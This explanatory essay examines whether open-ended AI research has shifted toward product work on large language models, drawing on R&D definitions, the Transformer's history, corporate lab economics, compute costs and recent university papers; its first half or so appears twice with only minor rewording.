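# Whether fundamental AI research has given way to product work on large language models

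## Fundamental research, product work and where AI research was done before 2022

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build and understand computer systems that do things people ordinarily need intelligence for, such as translating a text or recognising a face. University departments did most of this research for roughly the field's first half-century. In the 2010s large technology companies set up or bought their own laboratories, hired many leading academics and let them publish much of what they found. On November 30, 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and money and attention shifted toward the technology behind it, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal weights) trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

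Many researchers complain that open-ended research has lost ground to product work on LLMs, first in universities and then in company laboratories. One of them is Llion Jones, who with seven colleagues at Google invented the Transformer, the neural network design used in almost every LLM. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he told a San Francisco conference that all the new money and talent had somehow "caused the narrowing of the research that we're doing." Whether he is right depends a good deal on what counts as research and which earlier period is used for comparison.

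### Basic research, applied research and product work

The standard definitions of research and development (R&D) come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook government statisticians use to measure R&D spending. Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view." Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical goal. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process. The manual also defines "oriented basic research," which has a direction but no specific use yet, such as research on energy saving. Much company AI research before 2022 would probably fit that label. For example, a laboratory might study speech for years because its owner expected speech to matter one day.

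Fundamental research here means work to understand a question or find a new method, with no particular product in view. This is close to what the OECD manual calls basic research. Product work is work that people choose and judge by what it adds to something a company sells or will soon release. Most of it is experimental development, but it also includes applied studies that a manager approved because they would help the next release. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the people doing the work, which outsiders rarely see, and the OECD acknowledges that even researchers answering a survey may not yet know how their results could be used.

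Exploratory research pursues approaches outside the dominant one, with uncertain payoff, so what counts as exploratory changes as the dominant approach does. Neural networks were a minority interest in the early 2000s and the mainstream fifteen years later. Fundamental research can be done on the dominant approach, as when a linguist studies how an LLM represents grammar, and product work can be exploratory, as when a start-up builds a commercial system on a rival design. People who say that "real research" is dying often have either fundamental or exploratory research in mind but cite evidence that the other is declining.

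### Pasteur's quadrant and the Transformer

In a 1997 book, the political scientist Donald Stokes rejected the usual single line from pure to applied science and proposed a grid instead. One axis records whether the work seeks fundamental understanding, and the other whether considerations of use drive it (*Pasteur's Quadrant*, Washington State Magazine). The physicist Niels Bohr scores high on understanding and low on use, Thomas Edison the reverse, and Louis Pasteur high on both. Pasteur was trying to stop wine from spoiling, and his work led to both pasteurisation and the germ theory of fermentation, from which bacteriology grew (Arora and Belenzon, 2023, *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*).

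Much AI research falls in Pasteur's quadrant. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* gives the Transformer as its example, and the details of that case don't fit most simple ways of sorting research.

Before 2017 the best language systems used a type of neural network called the LSTM, which reads a text one step at a time. Noam Shazeer, another of the Transformer's inventors, told The Batch, in *AI Transformed*, that his frustrations with LSTMs were largely about hardware. On modern chips arithmetic is fast and moving data is slow. A chip that multiplies a single vector by a matrix of weights spends 99 percent of its time fetching the matrix from memory. To make up for this, engineers have to process many examples together, and the intermediate results then fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of text it can handle.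 A Transformer processes the whole sequence at once, using a mechanism called attention to compute, for each word, how much weight to give every other word.

The project began with an engineer's complaint, but by Jones's account no product manager had asked for a solution. He told the San Francisco audience that the work was "very organic, bottom up," that it grew out of lunches and whiteboard scrawls, and that nobody pressed the team to work on a particular project or publish a certain number of papers. His position may have influenced this account, since he was speaking years later as co-founder of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that recruits on the promise of research freedom. Even so, the project is hard to classify as product work. Under a strict definition it could count as applied research, because the team tested the design mainly on translation, which Google already offered as a service,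 but Brookings classifies it as basic research.

Some researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, doubted the Transformer's value when it appeared. R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that his team discussed that summer whether to look into Transformers and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan." Ray Mooney of the University of Texas told the magazine that he thought the Transformer was the wrong model of how language works and did not realise what it could do with enough data. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a Transformer that broke records on many language tests, and by the following year Google was using it in its search engine. OpenAI's GPT models, including those behind ChatGPT, are also Transformers.

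Classifying the 2017 paper by its motives gives a different answer from classifying it by its consequences. Every study that infers purpose from subject matter has the same problem, because a paper about LLMs may be a product team's progress report or an attempt to understand why the models work at all.

### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint bundles together four claims, any of which could be true while the rest are false.

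| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| AI research moved from universities to companies | Employers of the authors at leading conferences; jobs that new PhDs and professors take; which organisations train the strongest models |
| Company research moved toward products | Who laboratory heads report to; how managers divide computing power and staff; what researchers may publish; staff accounts of how projects win approval |
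| Universities and companies both moved toward LLMs | Subjects of papers, grants and theses over time, on one method of counting for both |
| Exploratory work shrank | Papers, people and computing power devoted to approaches outside the dominant one, both as a share and in absolute amount |

The move from universities to companies is the easiest change to document. Brookings reports that 38 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences had industry co-authors in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. It also reports that, across 20 standard tests, industry had the leading model, alone or with university partners, 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent of the time by 2022. These figures show a shift in who leads, but not that universities did less research, since a university's output can grow while its share falls, and many of the papers counted also have university authors. The figures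 also don't measure the purpose of the research. A professor who moves to a company and keeps working on the same questions can increase industry's share without changing the kind of research being done.

The claim that company research has turned toward products is much harder to check from outside, because the best evidence is in budgets and meetings. Published papers are a poor substitute, since a laboratory that stops publishing may have stopped doing research or may have started keeping it secret, and a publication database would look the same either way.

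Exploratory work can shrink as a share of a field while growing in amount. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year, 300 of them on unfashionable approaches, to 10,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them on such approaches. The share has dropped from 30 percent to 10 percent, but the amount has more than tripled. Someone worried that no one will be working on the next breakthrough should care mainly about the amount, while someone worried that young researchers face pressure to conform might reasonably care about the share. AI has grown so fast that the difference matters in practice.

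### The older company laboratories

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and the early centres of research were universities such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The US military paid for much of the work. Companies took part from the beginning, but Brookings describes a typical division of labour between universities and companies that lasted for decades.

The usual model for open-ended company research is older than AI and comes from electronics and chemistry. Arora and Belenzon write that in the 1870s and 1880s, large American firms mostly bought their inventions from outsiders and kept laboratories to test them. General Electric, AT&T, DuPont and Eastman Kodak were among the first to invest in their own scientific research. Arora, Belenzon, Kosenko and colleagues conclude from firm-level data from the 1920s and 1930s that these firms were making up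 for weak American universities. The firms that invested were mostly large, near the technological frontier and in industries with few competitors, and they concentrated on the sciences in which American universities lagged.

Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, is the usual example. Its scientists produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, and detected the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. Arora and Belenzon stress that the transistor owed much to having several disciplines in one lab. Bell's metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the Second World War, and without that skill the physicists' device would not have succeeded commercially. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) is the cautionary example. Its researchers invented the graphical user interface, which lets people operate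 a computer through pictures on a screen, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it.

### Why companies paid for open research, and why many stopped

Economists have several explanations for why companies pay scientists to publish their results, and *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, collects most of them. In-house scientists can recognise and adapt useful ideas from outside the firm, and publishing and going to conferences keeps them in touch with the people who have such ideas. Publications also give investors, customers and regulators evidence of the quality of the firm's work. They help with hiring too, because many good scientists want to publish, and some will accept lower pay if they can.

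Publishing has a further benefit for firms, which is that outsiders improve on the published research and the firms can then use the improvements. Shvadron (2024) tried to measure this in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, using 164,495 papers by American public companies from 1990 to 2012. Only 7 percent were cited in one of the company's own patents. For another 33 percent, outside researchers built on the paper and the company later cited that outside work in a patent. To separate the effect of attention from that of quality, he used chance differences in how prominent the other authors in the same journal issue were. Papers that got more follow-up work for this reason led to more later papers by the same company authors and more hiring of well-known scientists. The study covers only research that companies chose to publish, so it cannot show what would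 have happened if they had not published it.

Large American firms pulled back from scientific research despite these benefits. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific papers to 4,608 publicly traded companies for the years 1980 to 2006. Among firms that published at all, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of this change came from the arrival of new firms that never did much science. But firms that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back by about 25 percent a decade, mainly in highly cited papers and the more influential journals. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 at its peak in 1992 and 602 in 2006. Its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

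A fall in publications could mean that these firms did less research, or only that they published less of it. From 1989, for example, IBM's scientists had to earn between a quarter and a half of their points in the company's reward system through patents, which would pull anybody away from writing papers. The economists looked at prices to get around this problem. If research had become more expensive, or publishing riskier, a firm's existing scientific reputation should have become more valuable, since rivals would find it harder to match. If research had become less useful to its owner, that reputation should have lost value. It lost value, both on the stock market and in the prices that buyers paid for companies, while patents kept their value. This suggests that research had become less useful to the firms. The inference relies on a fairly simple model, and the three economists say they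 cannot definitively rule out the other explanations, but I know of no better evidence on the point in their data.

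## Fundamental research, product work and where AI research was done before 2022

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build and understand computer systems that do things people ordinarily need intelligence for, such as translating a text or recognising a face. University departments did most of this research for roughly the field's first half-century. In the 2010s large technology companies set up or bought their own laboratories, hired many leading academics and let them publish much of what they found. After the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, money and attention shifted toward the technology behind it, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal weights) trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

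Many researchers complain that open-ended research has lost ground to product work on LLMs, first in universities and then in company laboratories. One of them is Llion Jones, who invented the Transformer, the neural network design used in almost every LLM, with seven colleagues at Google. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he told a San Francisco conference that all the new money and talent had somehow "caused the narrowing of the research that we're doing." Whether he is right depends a lot on what counts as research and on which earlier period is used for comparison.

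### Basic research, applied research and product work

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook government statisticians use to count spending on research and development (R&D), gives the standard definitions. Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view." Applied research also seeks new knowledge but has a specific practical goal. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process. The manual also has a hybrid category, "oriented basic research," for work with a direction but no specific use yet, and gives energy saving as an example. Much company AI research before 2022 would probably fit that label. For example, a company might fund speech research for years because it expected speech to matter one day.

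For this complaint, fundamental research means work to understand a question or find a new method, with no particular product in view. That is close to what the manual calls basic research. Product work is work that people choose and judge by what it adds to something a company sells or will soon release. Most of it is experimental development, but it also includes applied studies that a manager approved because they would help the next release. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the people doing the work. Outsiders rarely see that purpose, and the OECD's drafters concede that even researchers answering a survey may not yet know how their results could be used.

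Exploratory research is work on unproven approaches other than the dominant one, so what counts as exploratory changes when the dominant approach does. Neural networks were a minority interest in the early 2000s and mainstream fifteen years later. Fundamental research can be on the dominant approach, as when a linguist studies how an LLM represents grammar, and product work can be exploratory, as when a start-up builds a commercial system on a rival design. People who say that "real research" is dying often mean that either fundamental or exploratory research is declining, but cite evidence about the other.

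### Pasteur's quadrant and the Transformer

In a 1997 book, the political scientist Donald Stokes rejected the usual line running from pure to applied science and replaced it with a grid. One axis records whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and the other whether it considers practical use, according to Washington State Magazine's *Pasteur's Quadrant*. The physicist Niels Bohr's work ranks high on understanding and low on use, Thomas Edison's the reverse, and Louis Pasteur's high on both. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) recounts how Pasteur's attempts to stop wine from spoiling led to both pasteurisation and the germ theory of fermentation, from which bacteriology grew.

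Much AI research sits in Pasteur's quadrant. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* gives the Transformer as an example, and the details of that case don't fit most simple ways of sorting research.

Before 2017 the best language systems were LSTMs, neural networks that read a text one step at a time. Noam Shazeer, another of the Transformer's inventors, explained in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that his frustrations with LSTMs were largely about hardware. On modern chips arithmetic is fast and moving data is slow. A chip that multiplies a single vector by a matrix of weights spends 99 percent of its time reading the matrix from memory. To use each read efficiently, engineers have to process many examples together, but the intermediate results then fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of text it can handle. A Transformer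 processes the whole sequence at once using attention, a mechanism that computes, for each word, how much weight to give every other word.

The project began with an engineer's complaint, but according to Jones no product manager had asked for a solution. He told the San Francisco audience that the project was "very organic, bottom up," that it grew out of lunches and whiteboard scrawls, and that nobody pressed the team to work on a particular project or publish a certain number of papers. Jones was speaking years later as co-founder of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that recruits on the promise of research freedom, which may have colored his account. Still, the project is hard to call product work. The team tested the design mainly on translation, which Google already offered as a service, so a strict statistician might classify it as applied research, though Brookings calls it basic research.

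Some researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, did not see the Transformer's value when it appeared in 2017. R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that his team asked that summer whether to look into Transformers and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan." Ray Mooney of the University of Texas told the magazine that he thought it was the wrong model of how language works and did not realise what it could do with enough data. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a Transformer that broke records on many language tests, and a year later Google was using it in its search engine. OpenAI's GPT models, including those behind ChatGPT, use the same design.

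Classifying the 2017 paper by its motives would give a different answer from classifying it by its consequences. Every study that infers purpose from subject matter has the same problem, because a paper about LLMs may report a product team's progress or try to understand why the models work at all.

### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest.

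| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| AI research moved from universities to companies | Employers of the authors at leading conferences; jobs that new PhDs and professors take; which organisations train the strongest models |
| Company research moved toward products | Who laboratory heads report to; how managers divide computing power and staff; what researchers may publish; staff accounts of how projects win approval |
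| Universities and companies both moved toward LLMs | Subjects of papers, grants and theses over time, on one method of counting for both |
| Exploratory work shrank | Papers, people and computing power on approaches outside the dominant one, both as a share and in absolute amount |

Evidence is easiest to find for the move of AI research from universities to companies. Brookings reports that 38 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences had industry co-authors in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. On 20 standard tests, industry, alone or with university partners, had the leading model 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent of the time by 2022. These figures show a shift in who leads, but not that universities did less research, since a university's output can grow while its share falls, and many of the counted papers also have university authors. The figures also don't measure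 the purpose of the research, which can stay the same when a professor joins a company and keeps working on the same questions.

The claim that company research has turned toward products is much harder to check from outside, because the best evidence is in budgets and meetings. Published papers are a poor substitute. A laboratory that stops publishing may have stopped doing research or started keeping it secret, and the two look the same in a publication database.

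The share of a field's work that is exploratory can fall while the amount grows. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year, of which 300 pursue unfashionable approaches, to 10,000, of which 1,000 do. The share drops from 30 percent to 10 percent, but the amount more than triples. Someone who worries that nobody is working on the next breakthrough should care mainly about the amount, though the share might reasonably concern someone who worries that young researchers face pressure to conform. AI has grown so fast that this distinction matters in practice.

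### The older company laboratories

AI took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The early centres were universities such as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and the US military paid for much of the work. Companies took part from early on, but Brookings describes a division of labour between universities and companies that lasted for decades.

The usual model of open-ended company research came from electronics and chemistry. Arora and Belenzon write that in the 1870s and 1880s large American firms mostly bought their inventions from outsiders and kept laboratories to test them. General Electric, AT&T, DuPont and Eastman Kodak led the way in investing in their own science. Arora, Belenzon and Kosenko conclude from firm-level data for the 1920s and 1930s that such firms invested in science to make up for weak American universities. The firms that invested were mostly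 large, near the technological frontier and in industries with few competitors, and they favoured the sciences in which American universities lagged.

Bell Labs, owned by the telephone company AT&T, is the usual example. Its scientists produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, and detected the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Arora and Belenzon stress how much the transistor benefited from having several disciplines in one lab. Bell's metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the Second World War, and without their work the physicists' device would not have succeeded commercially. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) is a cautionary example. Its researchers invented the graphical user interface, which lets people operate a computer through pictures on a screen, but Apple and Microsoft reaped most of the rewards.

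### Why companies paid for open research, and why many stopped

Economists have several explanations for why businesses pay scientists to give away their results, and *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, collects most of them. In-house scientists can recognise and adapt useful ideas from outside the firm, and publishing and going to conferences keeps them in touch with the people who have such ideas. Publications are evidence of the quality of a firm's work for investors, customers and regulators. They also help with hiring, because many good scientists want to publish, and some will accept lower pay to do so.

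Outsiders may also improve on what a firm publishes, and the firm can then use the improvements. Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, tried to measure this with 164,495 papers by American public companies from 1990 to 2012. Only 7 percent were cited in one of the company's own patents. For another 33 percent, outside researchers built on the paper and the company later cited that outside work in a patent. To separate the effect of attention from that of quality, Shvadron used chance differences in how prominent the other authors in the same journal issue were. When a paper drew more follow-up work for this reason, its company authors later published more and the company hired more well-known scientists. The study covers only research that companies chose to publish, so it does not show what would have happened had they kept that research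 private.

Large American firms cut back on scientific research despite these benefits. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific papers to 4,608 publicly traded companies from 1980 to 2006. Among firms that published at all, the average number of papers a year fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of this change came from new firms that never did much science. But firms already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, by about 25 percent a decade, mainly in highly cited papers and the more influential journals. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, a peak of 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

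These firms may have published less without doing less research. At IBM, for example, scientists had to earn between a quarter and a half of their points in the company's reward system through patents from 1989, which would have discouraged them from writing papers. To test this kind of explanation, the three economists looked at prices. If research had become more expensive, or publishing riskier, a scientific capability that a firm had already built should have become more valuable, since it would cost more to build afresh. If research had become less useful to its owner, that capability should have lost value. Its value fell, both on the stock market and in the prices that buyers paid for companies, while patents kept theirs. This suggests that research had become less useful to the firms, but the inference depends on a fairly simple model, and the economists say they cannot definitively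 rule out the other explanations.

The firms' inventions drew on science as much as ever, but doing the science had become less rewarding. One explanation is that firms could get it elsewhere. From the 1980s American universities patented and licensed much more actively, and Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, find that university inventions take the place of companies' own, although university-trained PhDs help companies innovate. Another is that rivals also used the firms' research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, traced patent citations to 800,000 company papers and found that firms do more research when their own inventions use it and less when their rivals' inventions do. Between 1980 and 2015 the rivals' use grew faster.

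### The AI laboratories

Microsoft opened Microsoft Research in 1991, a year before IBM's paper count peaked, and ran it much like a university department. The laboratories that shaped modern AI came about two decades later. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain began inside Google in 2011. Facebook, now Meta, founded its laboratory FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. OpenAI followed in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work, and accepted investment from Microsoft in 2019. Reorganisations have since brought most of these groups closer to products, but for some years they had unusual freedom to choose their research. DeepMind, for example, became famous for programs that played Atari games and Go, which were not part of Google's business.

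According to Brookings, Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019 alone, about as much as all US federal agencies together spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. *I, Google* (Yue 2023) examines what researchers got for giving up some independence. Its example is Geoffrey Hinton, who took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google, where he worked on distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. Google had an obvious interest in this because small models run on phones. But the work also continued Hinton's academic research, and Google's data and computers let him show that it worked at scale.

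Yue then looked at 3,965 researchers who held university and company posts at once, and compared the papers each person wrote with their university team and with their company team. After adjusting for field, papers with company involvement had 12 to 44 percent more citations. Company involvement also shifted topics toward language processing and engineering and away from problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics. A famous company's name attracts some citations by itself, so the gain in quality may be smaller than it looks. Fame explains the change of topic less easily, so employers influenced what researchers studied even in the laboratories' open years.

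These laboratories went against the general trend. Corporate publishing relative to sales stopped falling in the 2010s, according to the chapter of Shvadron's dissertation written with Arora, Belenzon and others, and company papers on AI, quantum computing and robotics rose sharply. As in the 1920s, a few rich firms faced little direct competition in their main businesses, and universities could not supply what the firms wanted, this time because they lacked the data and computers. The resemblance is only suggestive, but it means that comparing today's laboratories with those of 2015 measures them against an unusually generous period of company science.

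The economists' findings on leakage are also a reason to doubt that the arrangement was stable. Google published the Transformer in 2017 for anyone to use. OpenAI built its GPT series on the Transformer and in 2020 released GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, without making the code public.

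## Computing cost and the work left to universities

GPT-3 is the clearest example of why universities stopped building the largest models, because OpenAI published enough about it for outsiders to work out how much arithmetic its training took. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more per weight to work out how to adjust the weights. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per weight per token. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

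### How training outgrew university budgets

A developer who doubles both an LLM's weights and its training text needs four times the arithmetic. In early 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that an LLM's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as weights, text and compute grow. This gave companies a good reason to keep building bigger models, because they could forecast, before paying for one, roughly how much better it would predict text.

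*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, compared with every two years under Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in chips. At these rates, training compute grows 1,024-fold in five years, while the computing power available at a given price grows about 5.7-fold. A laboratory that wanted to keep its place among those training the largest models would therefore need about 180 times as much money at the end of the five years as at the start, and research grants don't grow that fast.

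Staffing was another obstacle. Engineers have to split a model too large for one chip across hundreds or thousands of chips, keep them synchronized and often restart the work by hand when hardware fails. Companies employ people to do this full time, while a PhD project usually has one student or a small team, and some of the academics who could have run a large cluster had left for companies. Many of the leading company laboratories also belong to or partner with cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so their researchers get computing free or at a discount.

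Besiroglu and colleagues add that many academics were never trying to build such models. A small improvement to a well-explored method can be worth a lot to a company with a product, but much less to a professor who wants to find something new. Part of the gap in compute therefore reflects different aims, and data on compute use cannot separate that part from the part caused by a lack of money.

### Counting who builds the large models

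Industry's share of the world's ten largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, as a three-year rolling average. Size here means the number of weights, a proxy for compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues studied a wider set of 650 notable models, which were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. University laboratories built about 65 percent of the quarter that used the most compute compared with other models of the same period in the early 2010s, and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built about 81 percent of this quarter in 2022.

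The gap was widest among models that learn from raw data without human labels, as LLMs do. The largest such model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences instead of text. It ran on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1 percent of the compute behind industry's largest model. Of 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. Chinese research organisations, helped by well-funded government-backed laboratories, produced a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, so the size of the gap also depends on what a country funds.

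To see whether the difference extends beyond record-breaking models to ordinary papers, the same researchers compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, and about 30 percent of these company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Other company teams had much the same resources as universities, so a company affiliation is weak evidence that a paper's research needed a lot of compute.

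A further test used about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10 percent rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 percent. This correlation fits the idea that compute pushed universities out, but companies may instead have moved into promising subfields for commercial reasons and brought large clusters with them. The measure also counts every paper by a mixed team as a loss to academia.

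By 2025 universities were producing very few notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 for that year. Companies produced 87 (91.6 percent), joint teams of companies and universities produced five, and academia produced one. OpenAI released 19. Google produced 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, while Stanford and Tsinghua University, the most productive universities, produced 26 each.

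The research group Epoch AI selects the models on the list by hand, using similar criteria, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. State-of-the-art results depend to a large extent on compute. A theorem, a new test or an explanation of how existing models work cannot appear on the list, however much it changes the field. Like the benchmark records, the list is better evidence of who leads than of how much research takes place at universities.

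### Harvard's cluster beside a company's

Few universities are as well equipped as Harvard, where the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, runs one of the largest academic computing clusters in the United States. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), it has 1,144 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), including 424 Nvidia H200s and 384 H100s. Each H200 or H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but a training run might get 40 percent of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

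The table uses those figures to estimate how long training runs of two sizes would take. One is the size of GPT-3's run, and the other is 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The last row is for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which said when it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

| Chips | GPT-3-sized run | Run of 10²⁵ operations |
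|---|---|---|
| 16 (Kempner's usual limit for one user) | 1.5 years | 50 years |
| 96 (Kempner's usual limit for one account) | 3 months | 8 years |
| 808 (all of Kempner's H100s and H200s) | 11 days | 1 year |
| 200,000 (xAI in 2025) | 1 hour | 1.5 days |

These rough estimates ignore memory limits, breakdowns and the trial runs that come before any large training run. They also assume that a huge cluster works as efficiently as a small one, which overstates the company's advantage. Still, Harvard could in principle reproduce a model from 2020 in under two weeks if everyone else stopped using the cluster.

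Harvard is considering a second cluster of about the same size for roughly $25 million, though the figure is not final. That is about $22,000 a chip. At that price, 200,000 chips would cost about $4.4 billion. The Kempner Institute exists because of a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Priscilla Chan. The gift pays out over 15 years, and a Yale task force reported that $150 million of it was for computing, a sum that also covers engineers' salaries.

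A new cluster would change what some Harvard researchers can try, though it would not bring the university near the frontier. The present cluster gives priority to affiliates of the Kempner Institute, while the new one would serve the whole university. Bernardo Sabatini, the institute's co-director, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs was "essentially infinite" and that large clusters allow months-long projects of a kind mostly missing from academia.

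### Falling prices and a moving frontier

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. A million such questions would have cost a researcher about $300,000 at the earlier price and about $400 at the later one.

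This is the cost of using a model that someone else has trained, so it helps academics who study models far more than those who want to build them. Training has become more efficient too. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which has almost 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4 and matches it on several benchmarks because its developers removed duplicates and low-quality text from the training data. The institute is much better equipped to train models than a typical university department, but the result suggests that careful data preparation can make up for much of a shortage of compute.

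The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Stanford HAI puts it at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A university with a flat budget can do more computing each year and still fall further behind. How much this matters depends on the research question. A two-year-old model can teach researchers a lot about how LLMs represent grammar, but they can't use it to learn how the most capable models behave when working unsupervised for a day, or whether a new training method still works at very large scale.

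### What university researchers do with less

Academics adapted early by studying models that companies had built. Google released BERT's weights in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT or its close relatives in 2019 and 65 in 2021, almost 3 percent of that year's papers. Researchers called the study of how BERT works "BERTology". Open-weight models like BERT give academics the results of training runs they could not have paid for.

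Companies gain from releasing weights much as they gain from publishing papers, because outsiders improve the work and hiring becomes easier. A popular model can also become a standard that rivals must follow. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that researchers' choice of topic depends on the tools available, so a company that releases a model can draw academics toward the questions it cares about.

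Several influential university results from 2025 came from this way of working. In January, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere published *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. Companies were then promoting "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI had not explained how it trained its own. The s1 team took an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on only 1,000 worked examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number that one user of Harvard's cluster may have at once. The team also used a crude method to make the model reason for longer, adding the word "Wait" to its output whenever it was about to stop. This often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The work still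 depended on companies, since Alibaba had paid for the original training and a Google model had generated the worked examples.

A team at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities used open-weight models to question reinforcement learning, a training method that companies were spending heavily on. Developers using this method let a model attempt many problems and reward it for correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the versions without it caught up and then solved more of the problems. The researchers concluded that the training made models better at picking out solutions they could already find and did not give them new ones. That conclusion applies to the models and training methods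 they tested, and company laboratories may have used versions that behave differently.

Theory needs the least compute. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, physicists at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and Bocconi University in Milan studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models have enough weights to copy their training pictures, yet they usually produce new ones. The paper attributes this to two stages of training. The time a model takes to learn to make good images doesn't depend on the number of training examples, while the time before it starts to copy is longer and grows in proportion to that number. With enough data, developers stop training well before copying begins. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, from MIT, offered an explanation for the smooth curve that had persuaded companies to build ever larger models. It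 proposes that LLMs store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere, and that widening the model reduces the interference in a predictable way. The MIT researchers developed the idea on a toy model and checked it against open-weight LLMs.

Universities also do much of the evaluation work, designing tests to find out what models do. *Artificial Hivemind*, led from the University of Washington, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots and compared many models' answers. Different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers, a pattern that a company comparing its product with a rival's has little reason to look for.

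The last four of these papers won best-paper or runner-up awards at NeurIPS in 2025, and university researchers led most of the other winning papers. The awards suggest that universities can still contribute to research on LLMs, although prize committees consist largely of academics, who may prefer the kind of work they do themselves. Most of this work is fundamental research, even though most of it concerns the dominant approach.

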